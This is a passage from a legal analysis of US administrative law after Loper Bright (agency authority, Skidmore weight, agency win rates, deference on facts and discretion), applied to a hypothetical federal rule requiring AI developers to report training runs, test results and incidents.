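The labour Board struggled with this in the hospital case. When the judges asked for the source of its claimed power over national labour policy, it cited its general authority to prevent unfair labour practices. Rao answered that Congress had limited that authority by workers' rights to free choice and majority representation, which the Board could not suspend. She accepted that courts review an agency's policy choices only for reasonableness when it acts within its power, but she thought the reasonableness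 of a rule cannot show that the agency had power to make it.

A court today would probably accept a "carry out" clause as support for deadlines, forms and measures to prevent evasion if the statute already creates the duty. It would be much more sceptical of a new kind of obligation. The wording of the Defense Production Act, the 1950 law behind a 2024 federal proposal for AI reporting, therefore matters a good deal.

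### Silence about a thing, a means or the power itself

Lawyers often say that a statute "is silent on AI", but that can describe three different problems.

Congress may have given an agency power over a category without mentioning a new thing that might belong to it. The Gun Control Act of 1968, for instance, covers weapons that use an explosive to fire a projectile or that "may readily be converted" to do so. It does not mention kits of parts that buyers finish at home. In 2022 the federal firearms bureau adopted a rule that treated some of these kits as firearms, which required their sellers to have licences and run background checks.

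The Supreme Court upheld that rule 7–2 in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025). Justice Gorsuch, writing for the majority, described a kit that a first-time user had turned into a working pistol in 21 minutes. He also pointed out that Congress had expressly included starter guns, which need some work before they can fire a bullet. The challengers had attacked the whole rule at once, so the government only had to show that some kits qualified. Justice Thomas dissented because he thought a kit of parts was not yet a weapon.

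Five days later, a federal judge in Texas ruled the other way on laboratory-developed tests, which a single laboratory designs and runs on patients' samples. The Food and Drug Administration had adopted a rule in 2024 to regulate these tests as medical "devices". The judge set the rule aside, holding that Congress's definition covers physical articles, such as instruments and machines, and that a laboratory-developed test is a professional service performed by laboratory staff. Congress had also passed a separate statute on laboratory quality, which suggested that it did not consider laboratories' work a device.

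Both courts decided for themselves what a word covered instead of leaving it to the agency. Before 2024, a court that found such a word unclear could ask the agency to explain its reading. A post on the blog Notice & Comment recounts how the appeals court in Washington once sent a case back so that the Secretary of Labor could better explain why a trucking company's premises were a "mine". After *Loper Bright*, the same court had to settle the definition itself.

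If a frontier model is not the kind of thing that a statute covers, the agency cannot use its power over that kind of thing to impose any of the five duties, even a short notice of a training run. How the developer offers the model could matter too. A developer whose customers reach the model only over the internet could argue, as the laboratories did, that it provides a service. That argument would be harder for a developer that lets customers download the model, since they receive something they can copy and run themselves.

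A second problem arises when the agency clearly has power over the subject but Congress did not mention the particular means. The herring dispute was of this kind. Here the duties come apart, and the outcome depends on which tools Congress did provide:

1. A notice of a large training run fits easily within a general power to require reports. The agency would mainly have to explain why the information serves the purpose for which it holds that power.
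2. Results of tests already run fit a power to demand records. A power to collect statistics would be weaker support, because Congress may have had totals in mind rather than a company's internal findings.
3. Prescribed tests need something closer to a power to set safety standards. An agency that may require a product to be safe can plausibly say how the maker must prove it, but a right to read existing records does not include a right to order new ones into existence.
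4. Incident reports also fit a power to require reports, if Congress allowed continuing reports as well as one-off requests. The 72-hour deadline would then be a detail.
5. An outside evaluator needs support for both the evaluator's access and the payment. An agency that could order the tests itself might argue that hiring an independent tester is one way of carrying them out.

These answers assume that the statute already covers the model. They could change if Congress imposed one of these duties on only some companies, since a court might then infer that Congress meant to exempt the rest.

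The third problem is the most serious, because Congress may never have given the agency power to command anybody. Some statutes only set goals, fund research or direct an agency to publish advice. The October 2026 practices on AI incidents, for example, show that agencies can define an incident and ask for reports without claiming power to compel them. If an agency with only such functions ordered developers to perform any of the five duties, it would almost certainly lose in court, even if the order required only the short notice of a training run. A clause authorizing "necessary" rules would probably not help, because an agency can give advice without binding rules. The lack of a penalty would also count against the agency. Smith took the penalty for unpaid observer fees as evidence that Congress expected boat owners to pay, and a developer could argue the opposite from a statute with no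 penalty for refusing.

### Whether delegation brings Chevron back

Some scholars expect courts to find delegations often enough to restore much of what agencies lost. Sohoni builds on the work of Thomas Merrill, another law professor, who argues that the effect of *Loper Bright* will depend on how broadly courts define delegation. If they define it broadly, agencies will again have room to choose and, within limits, to change their positions. Sohoni stresses that courts must uphold an agency that stays within the authority it was delegated.

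Desai, in *Loper Bright as Jurisprudence* (2025), goes further and calls the decision an "expressive act". In his view, the Court wanted to declare that judges have final authority on questions of law, and it gave them a tidier framework for weighing the same considerations as before. He notes in support that the majority did not name any agency interpretation that courts had wrongly upheld under *Chevron*. He also argues that judges still have limited time and less technical knowledge than agencies, so they have the same practical reasons to leave many agency choices in place.

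Several results fit this account. A court in Rhode Island upheld the herring rule without deference. Americans for Prosperity Foundation reports that in September 2025 the appeals court in Washington again upheld an energy regulator's reading that it had earlier accepted as reasonable under *Chevron*. The same court upheld efficiency standards for furnaces after finding that Congress had used terms broad enough to leave the Department of Energy some flexibility. Judge Rao dissented, and Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *D.C. Circuit Splits on Application of Loper Bright to Furnace Regulations* describes her objection as "Loper Bright Avoidance".

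The furnace case later came to support the other side. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *American Gas Association v. Department of Energy* (2026), the Supreme Court vacated the judgment in June 2026 after the government's lawyer conceded error. The Court did not decide what the statute means, but the appeals court had to reconsider the case. The hospital decision followed six weeks later. According to OCWR, a trial court had upheld a Labor Department rule under *Chevron* in a dispute over restaurant workers, and the appeals court vacated the rule because of *Loper Bright*. These cases show that the change from *Chevron* to *Loper Bright* can decide who wins, though they do not establish success rates.

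Judge Randolph made the best judicial case for a broad view of delegation in his dissent in the hospital case. He argued that *Loper Bright* ended only the assumption that unclear words delegate power, and that the labour board's discretion never depended on that assumption. He cited three decisions from the *Chevron* years in which the Supreme Court reviewed the board's rules deferentially without citing *Chevron*. In one, Justice Scalia wrote that the board can "of course" adopt presumptions contrary to fact to further a policy, such as a presumption that a union keeps its majority for a year after certification.

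The quotation is powerful, but Rao had an answer to the example. Congress itself barred new elections for a year after a valid one, and the presumption protects a union for roughly the same period. The Board's rule for new owners had no similar basis in the statute. Randolph also relied on a description of the Board as having "primary responsibility for developing and applying national labor policy". That description comes from the Court's opinions, and the Board had trouble naming a statutory provision that gives it this responsibility.

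Scholars who expect delegation to restore much of *Chevron* are probably right about established agencies working on familiar subjects. EPA has many express grants of authority over air pollution and can often cite one. An agency that wants to regulate frontier AI for the first time has a harder task because it must show that an old grant covers a new subject, and no line of Supreme Court opinions describes it as the body responsible for AI policy.

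### Decisions from the Chevron years

Agencies can still rely on past decisions that upheld their actions, though perhaps only for limited purposes. The Supreme Court protected earlier holdings "that specific agency actions are lawful", but a new AI reporting rule would be a new action. If an agency cited an old decision about the same clause of its statute, a court could reply that the decision upheld a different rule.

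The protection also depends on the old decision being settled law. In the hospital case, the Board argued that the protection covered the 2024 decision upholding its rule. Rao refused to apply it because that decision was the court's first on the subject, the hospital had asked the Supreme Court to review it, and the Supreme Court had vacated it with instructions to reconsider.

The legal effect of these settled decisions is unclear. Sohoni finds the Court's treatment of them odd, because a court that upheld an agency's reading as reasonable did not hold that the statute has that meaning. Suppose EPA now wanted to drop the bubble rule and count every boiler separately. Under *Chevron* it could have switched from one reasonable reading to the other. Now the statute has a single best reading, and the 1984 decision never established which of the two it is. An agency might be unable to change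 a policy that the Court once upheld because the agency was free to change it.

Lower courts also disagree about whether a panel can revisit precedents based on *Chevron* after *Loper Bright*. Appeals courts normally sit in panels of three judges, who must follow their own court's earlier decisions. Americans for Prosperity Foundation describes a dissent by judges who wanted their full court to rehear a case because the panel thought *Loper Bright* prevented it from revisiting such a precedent. On the panel's view, an old decision in an agency's favor stands until the full court or the Supreme Court overrules it.

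### Judge Randolph's footnote

In a footnote to his dissent, Randolph also attacked the reasoning of *Loper Bright* itself. The 2024 majority had faulted *Chevron* for ignoring section 706 of the APA, which tells courts to decide all relevant questions of law. Randolph replied that section 706 did not apply in *Chevron* because the Clean Air Act has its own judicial review provision, which displaces section 706 for the actions it covers. He blamed later courts, including the Supreme Court, for extending the *Chevron* formula to cases where section 706 did apply.

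He may be wrong about the facts. Vecchione (2026), in *The Hospital Menonita Dissent Demonstrates Why Loper Bright Must be Constitutionalized*, reports a scholar's view that the Clean Air Act's special provision did not cover the bubble rule, and that EPA said so when it made the rule. If that is right, Section 706 applied by default. Vecchione represented fishing companies in *Relentless* and opposes deference, but he treats the point as disputed.

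Even if Randolph is right, the mistake would not change the result in *Loper Bright*, because the fisheries statute incorporates the APA and section 706 governed the herring cases. The footnote matters more for statutes with their own review provisions. *Does Loper Bright Apply to the Clean Air Act?* identifies several, including the Clean Air Act and the labour statute, that lack the words the Court relied on. An agency acting under one of these statutes could argue that Congress never told courts to stop deferring in cases under it.

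Vecchione takes the argument seriously enough to want the Supreme Court to rest its rule on the Constitution, which would defeat the argument. For now, an agency would be unwise to rely on it. Rao applied *Loper Bright* in full to the labour statute, even though that statute has a separate review provision, on the ground that interpreting statutes independently is part of a judge's traditional job.

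## Weighing the agency's own view, and how agencies have fared

Courts no longer have to accept an agency's reading of its statute, but the *Loper Bright* majority said they can still consider how persuasive it is under *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944). An agency defending a new AI reporting rule would certainly cite *Skidmore*, but it should not expect much help, because courts disagree about how much of the decision survives and a new rule does badly on several of its factors.

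### The firefighters in Fort Worth

*Against Deferential Skidmore* (McGinnis and Pillari, 2026) traces the case to firefighters at a meat-packing plant in Fort Worth, Texas. They worked ordinary eight-hour days, and several nights a week they also had to stay in the company's fire hall or within hailing distance of it, with nothing to do unless an alarm went off. They sued for overtime pay. The Supreme Court held that waiting could count as work under the federal wage law but declined to set a formula for deciding when it does.

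The Labor Department Administrator who enforced that law knew many jobs with long idle periods. No statute required courts to defer to him, but Justice Jackson wrote that the Administrator's views could still guide them. The weight of those views would depend on how thoroughly he had considered the question, how sound his reasoning was, whether he had been consistent, and whatever else gave them "power to persuade, if lacking power to control".

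Expertise was the reason for listening to the Administrator, and the *Loper Bright* majority wrote that an agency's view may be especially informative when it rests on facts within the agency's expertise. The majority also noted that courts had historically given particular respect to readings that officials adopted soon after Congress passed a law and then kept. Those officials may have known how people understood the words at the time, which a judge can't easily recover decades later.

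### Disagreement among the appeals courts

The regional federal appeals courts, called circuits, have treated *Skidmore* quite differently since 2024. The Ninth Circuit, in the West, gave it the most force. In *Lopez v. Garland* (2024), it reviewed a deportation order that depended on whether a theft was a crime involving "moral turpitude". The judges accepted the Board of Immigration Appeals' rule for deciding that as thorough, consistent and expert. Michael Kagan, a law professor quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Courts Wrestling With Agency Leeway After Chevron's End* (2025), objected that they never worked out the best reading of the statute for themselves. The full court later refused to rehear the case. Judge Bumatay dissented, and Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026) endorses the dissent.

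The Fourth Circuit, which includes Maryland, Virginia and the Carolinas, has treated *Skidmore* as mandatory. In January 2025 it sent a prisoner's case back because the trial judge had relied on *Chevron* and had not asked whether the Bureau of Prisons' reading was persuasive. In April it followed the Ninth Circuit on the theft rule.

In *Mayfield*, the overtime case, the Fifth Circuit doubted that *Skidmore* deference still serves a purpose. Judge Elrod reasoned that deference is unnecessary when an agency's reading is the best one and undeserved when it isn't. She added that the Labor Department would have met the *Skidmore* standard anyway, because it had set minimum salaries for decades and had always claimed the power to do so.

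Elrod's dilemma assumes that the judge already knows which reading is best. A judge who is still undecided between two readings could reasonably treat the agency's experience as evidence for one of them. Her argument shows that *Skidmore* cannot override a judge's conclusion, but it leaves open whether *Skidmore* can help the judge reach one.

Gluck (2025), in *A year after Loper Bright*, reports that judges in the Sixth and Eleventh Circuits have disagreed about whether *Skidmore* survives, although nearly every other circuit has cited it favourably. Goodwin and Holm (2026), in *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts*, a study for the Center for Progressive Reform, found that some judges apply the *Skidmore* factors when they choose to, some only where the agency has special expertise, and a few in every case.

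### Long practice at the Supreme Court

The Supreme Court has not resolved the split. By Gluck's count, the majority and Justice Gorsuch together cited *Skidmore* approvingly nine times in *Loper Bright*, but the Court did not mention it in the following year. The Court still used part of the idea, which she calls "Shadow Skidmore". When it upheld the rule on gun kits in *VanDerStok*, it first interpreted the statute on its own and then noted that the firearms bureau had long taken the same view. It did much the same in cases about a federal panel on preventive medicine and about telephone subsidies. In the preventive medicine case, Justice Kavanaugh wrote that the agency's practice "buttresses" the Court's reading.

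Gluck compares this to the 1980s, when judges who were turning to strictly textual interpretation still added some legislative history at the end of an opinion to reassure readers. They eventually stopped, and she thinks references to agency practice could disappear the same way. But she also sees lower courts citing *Skidmore* where Congress was silent or the policy was complicated, which might lead back to something like *Chevron*.

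Americans for Prosperity Foundation reads the same Supreme Court cases more narrowly. On its account, an agency's view matters only as evidence of what the statute's words originally meant to the public, so only long-standing, consistent practice counts. If that is right, an agency's reading in support of a new AI rule would get no weight under *Skidmore*, however much its staff knew about AI. The Court's recent cases fit this account well, since the agency in each had a long-standing practice. They don't prove it, because the Court has not had to decide how much weight to give a recent but expert reading.

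### The case against extra weight

McGinnis and Pillari distinguish two versions of *Skidmore*. Under the "educational" version, a judge treats the agency like an expert witness and accepts its argument only as far as the argument is convincing. Under the "deferential" version, the judge gives the argument some extra weight because an agency is making it. McGinnis and Pillari want courts to use only the educational version.

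They argue mainly that section 706 of the APA, as the *Loper Bright* majority read it, rules out this extra weight just as it ruled out *Chevron*. They also deny that Congress silently adopted deferential *Skidmore* when it wrote the APA in 1946. Until then, the Supreme Court had used *Skidmore* only in disputes over wages and back pay. They think the Court's real concern was fairness to employers, who relied on official advice and faced severe penalties if it was wrong.

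They also argue that an agency's experts must already have explained the technical issues to the political appointees who approved the rule, so the experts can explain them to a judge too. If the appointees ignored the experts, they say, there is no expertise to defer to. A court could rarely find out which happened, because agencies may keep their internal deliberations confidential.

The argument from section 706 is strong, but the historical argument is less convincing. The Court's 1944 ruling in *Skidmore* helped the firefighters, not their employer. The statutory defence for employers who follow official guidance, which McGinnis and Pillari cite in support, dates from 1947. They also have to explain why the *Loper Bright* majority quoted *Skidmore* so approvingly if it meant to reject the usual reading of it. They acknowledge that most scholars think the deferential version survived.

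The best reply to the practical argument is that a judge may follow an explanation without being able to check it. A judge with no training in machine learning can't easily tell a sound account of how a model evaded its safeguards from a merely plausible one. Such a judge can sensibly ask whether the agency has long experience, did the work carefully and has been consistent, which are roughly the *Skidmore* factors. Online research doesn't help much with a frontier model whose test results nobody has published, though McGinnis and Pillari suggest that a judge can now look up nearly anything that way.

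They accept, though, that judges may assess an expert's credibility, so the remaining dispute is whether the government's expert should get more credit than an equally qualified expert for the other side. They seem to be right that the government's expert should not. A developer's researchers probably know its models better than any federal official does, and nothing in section 706 directs a court to prefer the official.

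### A new AI reporting rule

Suppose that in 2027 an agency relies on a statute several decades old to issue a notice-and-comment rule requiring that serious AI incidents be reported within 72 hours.

Thoroughness and reasoning are the factors the agency can control most. It can study past incidents, publish its evidence, answer the developers' objections and tie each requirement to words in the statute. If officials announced a demand in an interview, courts would give it almost no credit on either factor.

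Technical expertise can help an agency justify its definition of an incident and its reporting deadline. Engineers can explain why a model's unauthorised actions are dangerous even if nobody outside the company was harmed, or why evidence of what happened may vanish within days. But that expertise has little bearing on whether Congress meant to include reports of this kind when it let an agency collect "reports". NIST and NSA wrote the October 2026 practices on AI incidents, but a different agency may have the power to compel reports and need to rely on their expertise.

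The agency's reading would get no support from its age, because the agency would be announcing it long after Congress passed the statute. A developer would ask why nobody had noticed the power before. The agency could answer that there were no frontier models to report on. That would explain the delay, but the agency would still lack the long practice that the Supreme Court has been citing.

Consistency is harder to predict. An agency that never took a position does not contradict itself by adopting a new reading. A developer might quote the October practices, in which three agencies described sharing incident reports as voluntary. That is weak evidence of a contrary position, because an agency can invite reports without denying that it could require them. The agency's case would be much weaker if an earlier administration had considered the same statute and concluded that it did not grant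 that power.

Older data suggest how much this might matter. Barnett and Walker (2017), in *Chevron in the Circuit Courts*, coded 1,558 agency interpretations that federal appeals courts reviewed between 2003 and 2013. Under all standards of review combined, agencies won 82.3 percent of the time with long-standing readings, 65.9 percent with new ones, and 59.8 percent with readings that contradicted an earlier position. Among the contradictory readings, those that followed a change of administration or had no clear explanation did worst. (Some of the advantage of old readings may have nothing to do with age, because an obviously wrong reading is less likely to last.)

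An agency will also need to revise its rule as models change, and judges could give its view less weight if they treat every revision as a reversal. Bressman and Stack (2025), in *Regulatory Settlement, Stare Decisis, and Loper Bright*, argue that judges should not. They looked at 96 decisions from 2004 to 2024 in which the appeals court in Washington upheld a regulation as a reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The agencies were then free to switch to another reasonable reading, but did so only three times. Much more often they updated details, corrected errors or responded to new facts. An agency that lengthens its list of reportable incidents because models have acquired new abilities should therefore explain which facts changed and state that it still reads the statute the same way.

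A court can reject an agency's reading of a statute even when the reading is longstanding and the agency is expert. In October 2026 the Eighth Circuit unanimously rejected the Federal Reserve's cap on debit-card fees, the 2011 rule that the truck stop Corner Post had challenged. The Federal Reserve adopted the rule a year after Congress passed the statute, and few agencies know more about payments. But Congress had told it to disregard costs not specific to a particular transaction, and according to National Law Review's *Eighth Circuit Invalidates Federal Reserve's 21-Cent Debit Card Interchange Fee Cap* (2026), the court found that the Federal Reserve had included some of them.

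### Presidents and reversals

Agencies may find it harder to stay consistent after *Trump v. Slaughter*, which the Supreme Court decided 6–3 on June 29, 2026. The Court overruled a 90-year-old precedent that let the President fire members of commissions such as the FTC, who served fixed terms, only for misconduct or similar reasons. He could already dismiss the heads of departments such as Commerce at will. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that a president needs officers he can trust. Justice Sotomayor, dissenting, accused the majority of imposing its own theory of "total executive control". In a separate case that day, the Court voted 5–4 to leave a governor of the Federal Reserve in office while she challenges her dismissal, so the Fed keeps some protection.

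The decision did not change how courts read statutes, so its effect on *Skidmore* is indirect. When commissioners had protected, staggered terms, a new president usually had to wait to change a commission's policy. Now he can replace the members who disagree with him. Daniel Tarullo, a Harvard law professor and former Federal Reserve governor, told NPR that he expects policy to swing more between administrations as presidents of both parties use this power (KPCW, *Supreme Court takes sledgehammer to much of federal government's regulatory structure*). If the FTC required incident reports under one president and disclaimed the authority under the next, courts would give neither reading much weight for consistency.

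Independent commissions may also lose an advantage in court. In Barnett and Walker's data, they won 77 percent of the time, compared with 70.2 percent for executive agencies. The study doesn't establish that independence caused the difference, but a commission that changes its position as often as an executive department is unlikely to be more persuasive.

Under *Loper Bright*, however, once a court has settled on the best reading of a statute, a later administration cannot simply choose another. An agency can still try to present its reversal as correcting a legal mistake. The Trump administration has narrowed the definition of "harm" to endangered species. Mehta (2026), in *Feds Say End Of Chevron Deference Justifies ESA 'Harm' Rule*, reports that government lawyers defended the change in two federal courts by pointing to the end of *Chevron*. Stevenson (2026), in *Trump bets Chevron's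 fall lets him rewrite rules for imperiled wildlife*, calls this a bet because one of the administration's largest environmental rollbacks is at risk if judges disagree.

If a court held that an old statute does not authorise an agency to require AI incident reports, a later president who wanted them would probably have to find another statute or persuade Congress to pass a new one. The first administration to take the question to court could therefore settle it for its successors.

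### How often agencies win

Goodwin and Holm collected 91 lower-court decisions from the first 14 months after *Loper Bright* that dealt with its method in some depth. They counted a case as an agency win if the court agreed with the agency's reading of the statute, even if the court struck down the rule for another reason. Agencies won 52 cases, or 57 percent.

| How the court resolved the question | Cases | Agency wins |
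|---|---|---|
| An earlier *Chevron* decision controlled | 5 | 5 (100%) |
| The text was unambiguous | 19 | 4 (21%) |
| Congress had delegated discretion | 18 | 16 (89%) |
| Best reading, using a *Skidmore* factor | 15 | 8 (53%) |
| Best reading, without *Skidmore* | 34 | 19 (56%) |

The study reports 19 percent for the cases with unambiguous text, but 4 of 19 is 21 percent. The last row is the remainder after subtracting the other rows.

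The figures show no benefit from *Skidmore*, and Goodwin and Holm advise litigants not to make it a priority. But with only 15 cases, one different result would move the win rate by almost seven points. The 15 also include a few cases in which judges used the *Skidmore* factors against the agency, and others in which judges never cited *Skidmore* and may not have had it in mind. If judges turn to *Skidmore* mainly when they are struggling, as Gluck suspects, it could help agencies win hard cases without raising their average win rate.

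The rows on delegation and unambiguous text are less useful than they look. Goodwin and Holm suggest that an agency should argue that its statute is ambiguous, since agencies did badly when courts found the text clear. Americans for Prosperity Foundation correctly objects that *Loper Bright* does not require a finding of ambiguity before a court looks for the best reading. Also, a judge who has concluded that an agency is wrong will often write that the text is clear, so the finding of clarity may follow from the result. The same pattern appeared under *Chevron*. In Barnett and Walker's study, agencies won 39 percent of the interpretations that courts resolved at the first step, where they asked whether Congress had answered the question, and 93.8 percent of those that reached the second.

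Goodwin and Holm compare the 57 percent win rate they found for agencies with the 77.4 percent that Barnett and Walker found where courts applied *Chevron*. The overall win rate in the older study, 71 percent, is a fairer comparison, because both overall figures include cases that courts decided without reaching the question of deference. By that comparison, the agencies' win rate still fell by 14 points.

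Between 2003 and 2013, agencies won 38.5 percent of the time when courts gave them no deference and 56 percent under *Skidmore*. If the standard of review alone determined results, abolishing *Chevron* should have pushed the overall rate well below 57 percent. The likely explanation is that courts in those years often withheld deference because an agency had acted informally or had a weak claim to authority, and many of those agencies would have lost under any standard.

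Groups on opposite sides accept the new figure but disagree about what it means. In *The Dawn of the Loper Bright Era*, the Center for Progressive Reform sees a significant increase in judges second-guessing agencies. Americans for Prosperity Foundation replies that one would expect a lower rate if *Chevron* had encouraged agencies to exceed their authority and judges were now stopping them. A win rate can't settle the disagreement because it doesn't show which rejected readings were wrong.

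In January 2026 a Justice Department lawyer said that appeals courts had "mostly upheld" agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes since *Loper Bright*, as Lucero (2026) reports in *Courts Back Agencies Despite Loper Bright Ruling, DOJ Says*. This does not show that win rates have held steady, as some have inferred, because "mostly" could also describe a rate of 57 percent. The department also defends agencies in these cases, so it has an interest in describing their record favorably.

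### Why win rates prove so little

The largest study, Stiglitz's *Deference Realities* (2026), found that agencies did not consistently win more often when the law became more deferential. It started from about 500,000 published decisions of the Supreme Court and the federal appeals courts going back to 1875. Legal experts labelled a sample, and language models trained on those labels identified how agencies had fared in the rest. Stiglitz compared the years before 1937, when courts are usually thought to have deferred little, with the decades between 1937 and *Chevron* and with the *Chevron* years.

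He suggests two reasons. Courts have too little time to examine most agency decisions from scratch, so they tend to go along with agencies whatever the formal rule. When judges do care about a case, any of the doctrines leaves them room to reach the result they want. His data stop before *Loper Bright*, so they don't cover that decision's effects.

Stiglitz also limits what he claims from his result, because agencies and their opponents adjust to the law. Suppose that under *Chevron* an agency adopts ten rules, companies challenge all of them, and courts uphold seven. After 2024, the agency's lawyers tell it to drop the four with the weakest support in the statute. It adopts the other six, and courts uphold four. Its win rate barely changes, from 70 to 67 percent, but it has four rules in force instead of seven. An AI reporting rule that an agency never proposes because its lawyers expect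 to lose won't appear in any of these studies.

Selection effects can also exaggerate the change. Agencies wrote most of the rules in Goodwin and Holm's cases while they could still count on *Chevron*, so some rules rested on readings that a cautious lawyer would avoid today. Agencies might win more often once they learn to write rules for the new standard. They will also win more often if the end of *Chevron* encourages challengers to bring weaker cases.

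Outcomes also vary with the judges. Bloomberg Law's *Growing Judicial Polarization Complicates NLRB's Court Tests* (2026) found that since March 2021 the labour board had won 70 percent of its appeals before panels with a majority of Republican appointees and 81 percent before panels with a majority of Democratic appointees. That 11-point gap is nearly as large as the whole drop since the *Chevron* years. Presidents appointed many new judges between 2013 and 2024, so comparing the two periods partly measures a change in the judges.

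Disputes that courts have decided under both standards are a better test than these averages, because the rule and the statute stay the same. Agencies lost the restaurant and hospital disputes the second time and have so far won the herring dispute, but these cases are few, and sometimes different judges heard them the second time.

The overall win rate of 57 percent is a poor forecast for an agency considering an AI reporting rule. Even under *Chevron*, agencies won somewhat less often than average, 70.5 percent of the time, when the dispute was over the reach of their own jurisdiction. The agency's odds depend far more on whether it can find a statute that a judge will read as delegating the decision to it.

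## Where courts still defer: facts, technical judgment and specialised fields

Even when a statute supports an AI reporting rule, the agency has to defend its choices under that statute, such as which developers must report, which incidents count and how soon a report is due. Courts defer to agencies on most of these points about as much as they did before 2024, because *Loper Bright* concerned the meaning of statutes. Courts still give agencies leeway on facts, predictions, policy choices and, within limits, the meaning of their own regulations.

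### Facts and predictions

Courts defer to agencies on facts under section 706 of the APA. After a formal hearing, a court accepts the agency's findings if substantial evidence supports them, which means enough evidence for a reasonable person to reach the same conclusion. For an ordinary notice-and-comment rule, the court asks whether the agency's factual conclusions were arbitrary, a test that is usually about as strict. The practice predates the APA, and the Supreme Court noted in *Loper Bright* that in the 1930s it often treated an agency's findings as binding if evidence supported them, while deciding legal questions itself.

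Courts defer most when an agency has to predict something that nobody can yet observe. In the 1970s the Nuclear Regulatory Commission told its licensing boards to assume that permanently stored nuclear waste would release nothing harmful into the environment. No permanent storage site existed, so nobody could test the assumption. The Supreme Court upheld it without dissent in *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983). The Commission had admitted the uncertainty and offset it with cautious assumptions elsewhere in the same rule. Justice O'Connor wrote that a court must generally be "at its most deferential" when an agency makes predictions within its special expertise at the frontiers of science.

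A forecast that models above a certain size will soon be able to break into protected networks is a prediction of this kind. But the agency would need relevant expertise. The Commerce Department could point to NIST's work on AI, while an agency with no technical staff in the field would have a weaker claim. Any agency would also do better to admit what it doesn't know.

Some questions mix fact and law, such as whether a particular event was a "serious incident". In *Gray v. Powell* (1941), the Supreme Court accepted an agency's conclusion that a railway with arrangements to burn coal from several mines was not a coal "producer". The *Loper Bright* majority described this deference as limited to decisions bound up with facts and noted that the Court had applied it inconsistently. In *Gray*, the Court also interpreted another phrase of the coal statute without deferring. A court today might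 therefore defer to an agency on whether one event met the definition of an incident, especially if Congress had assigned that decision to the agency. The court would still decide for itself whether the statute let the agency define incidents to include events that harmed nobody.

### Choices within delegated discretion

When a statute lets an agency choose, section 706 requires the choice to be reasoned. The leading case is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). The federal car-safety agency had required carmakers to install either airbags or automatic seat belts. In 1981 it dropped the requirement because carmakers planned to comply almost entirely with belts that passengers could detach, and it no longer expected much benefit from those. The Court found this arbitrary because the agency had not discussed requiring airbags instead.

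Under *State Farm*, an agency must examine the relevant data and explain how the facts led to its choice. It loses if it relied on factors Congress did not want it to consider, ignored an important part of the problem, contradicted its own evidence, or reached a result too implausible to attribute to expertise. The court judges only the reasons the agency gave when it acted, so the agency's lawyers can't supply better ones later.

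Agencies sometimes lose under this test. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), decided the day before *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court voted 5–4 to suspend a federal plan for limiting air pollution that drifts across state lines. The majority thought EPA had not properly answered comments asking whether the plan, designed for 23 states, would still make sense if some of them dropped out.

On the fourth duty, developers might comment that 72 hours is too short to tell a loss of control from an ordinary software fault, and propose a brief notice within three days and a full report after thirty. The agency may reject that proposal, but it has to say why. If it never mentions the proposal, it could lose in court even if nobody disputes its power to require reports.

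### The Utah railway

The Supreme Court explained most fully how this deference fits with *Loper Bright* in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. The Surface Transportation Board had approved a railway to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin, after a study of more than 3,600 pages. The federal appeals court in Washington faulted the Board for not fully examining the effects of the extra oil drilling at one end and refining at the other.

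The Supreme Court reversed 8–0. According to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*, it held that the appeals court should have given the Board substantial deference and had misread NEPA as requiring the Board to study projects separate in time or place from the railway. Justice Kavanaugh drew on *Baltimore Gas*. The law firm Fredrikson highlights his view that an agency's "predictive and scientific judgments" get this deference when the agency assesses effects and decides how far a study should extend. Three Justices agreed only with the result.

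Bendisz explains in *Administrative Law’s Neoclassical Turn in Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* that the Court reconciled *Seven County* with *Loper Bright* partly by insisting on a bright line around legal interpretation. A court interprets the statute for itself, then defers to the agency's discretionary choices within it.

The line between legal questions and discretionary choices is less clear in practice. Whether a railway study must cover distant oil wells could depend on what NEPA requires or on how thorough the Board chose to be, and the Court treated it as both. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) leaves open whether the decision clarified the old standard, modified it or announced a new one. The distinction matters more since *Chevron* ended, because courts now give agencies no deference on questions of law but a great deal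 on discretionary choices. An agency defending an AI rule will therefore describe as much of it as possible as discretionary. It can plausibly claim discretion over how detailed a report must be, but not over whether the word "report" covers the results of newly ordered tests.

NEPA cases also show that courts can defer on content while doubting an agency's power. In November 2024, two judges of the appeals court in Washington concluded that the White House's environmental council had never had authority to issue binding NEPA regulations, although it had done so since the 1970s. Most of the court's judges later called that conclusion unnecessary to the case.

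### An agency's reading of its own rule

Courts sometimes defer to an agency's reading of its own rule when the rule is unclear. This is called *Auer* deference, after a 1997 case, and it rests on a presumption that Congress would want the agency that wrote a rule to explain it. In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), a Vietnam veteran disputed the Department of Veterans Affairs' reading of the word "relevant" in its rule on reopening benefit claims. The Supreme Court kept *Auer* deference but limited it heavily.

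A court defers to an agency's reading of its own rule only if the rule is still genuinely ambiguous after the court has tried every ordinary tool of interpretation. The reading must also be reasonable, represent the agency's official position, draw on its expertise and reflect considered judgment. Courts don't defer to an argument the agency's lawyers devised for the lawsuit, or to a new reading that unfairly surprises the people the rule binds.

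Suppose an AI rule requires reports of "serious" incidents, and the agency later announces that near-misses have always counted as serious. If it then penalises a developer for not reporting a near-miss last year, the developer has a good objection under *Kisor*. The agency also can't avoid *Loper Bright* by copying a vague phrase from the statute into its rule and then interpreting the copy. The Supreme Court refused to defer to such an interpretation in *Gonzales v. Oregon* (2006).

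*Loper Bright* (2024) did not overrule *Kisor*, but it rejected a presumption similar to the one behind *Kisor*, so an agency would be safer writing its definitions into the rule.

### Statutes that set their own standard

Congress can also tell courts how closely to review a particular kind of decision. *Urias-Orellana v. Bondi*, decided in March 2026, involved a family from El Salvador who sought asylum after death threats and an assault. The immigration judge believed their account but held that the harm did not amount to "persecution", and the administrative appeals board agreed. The family argued that applying a legal term to undisputed facts is a legal question, which *Loper Bright* requires courts to decide for themselves.

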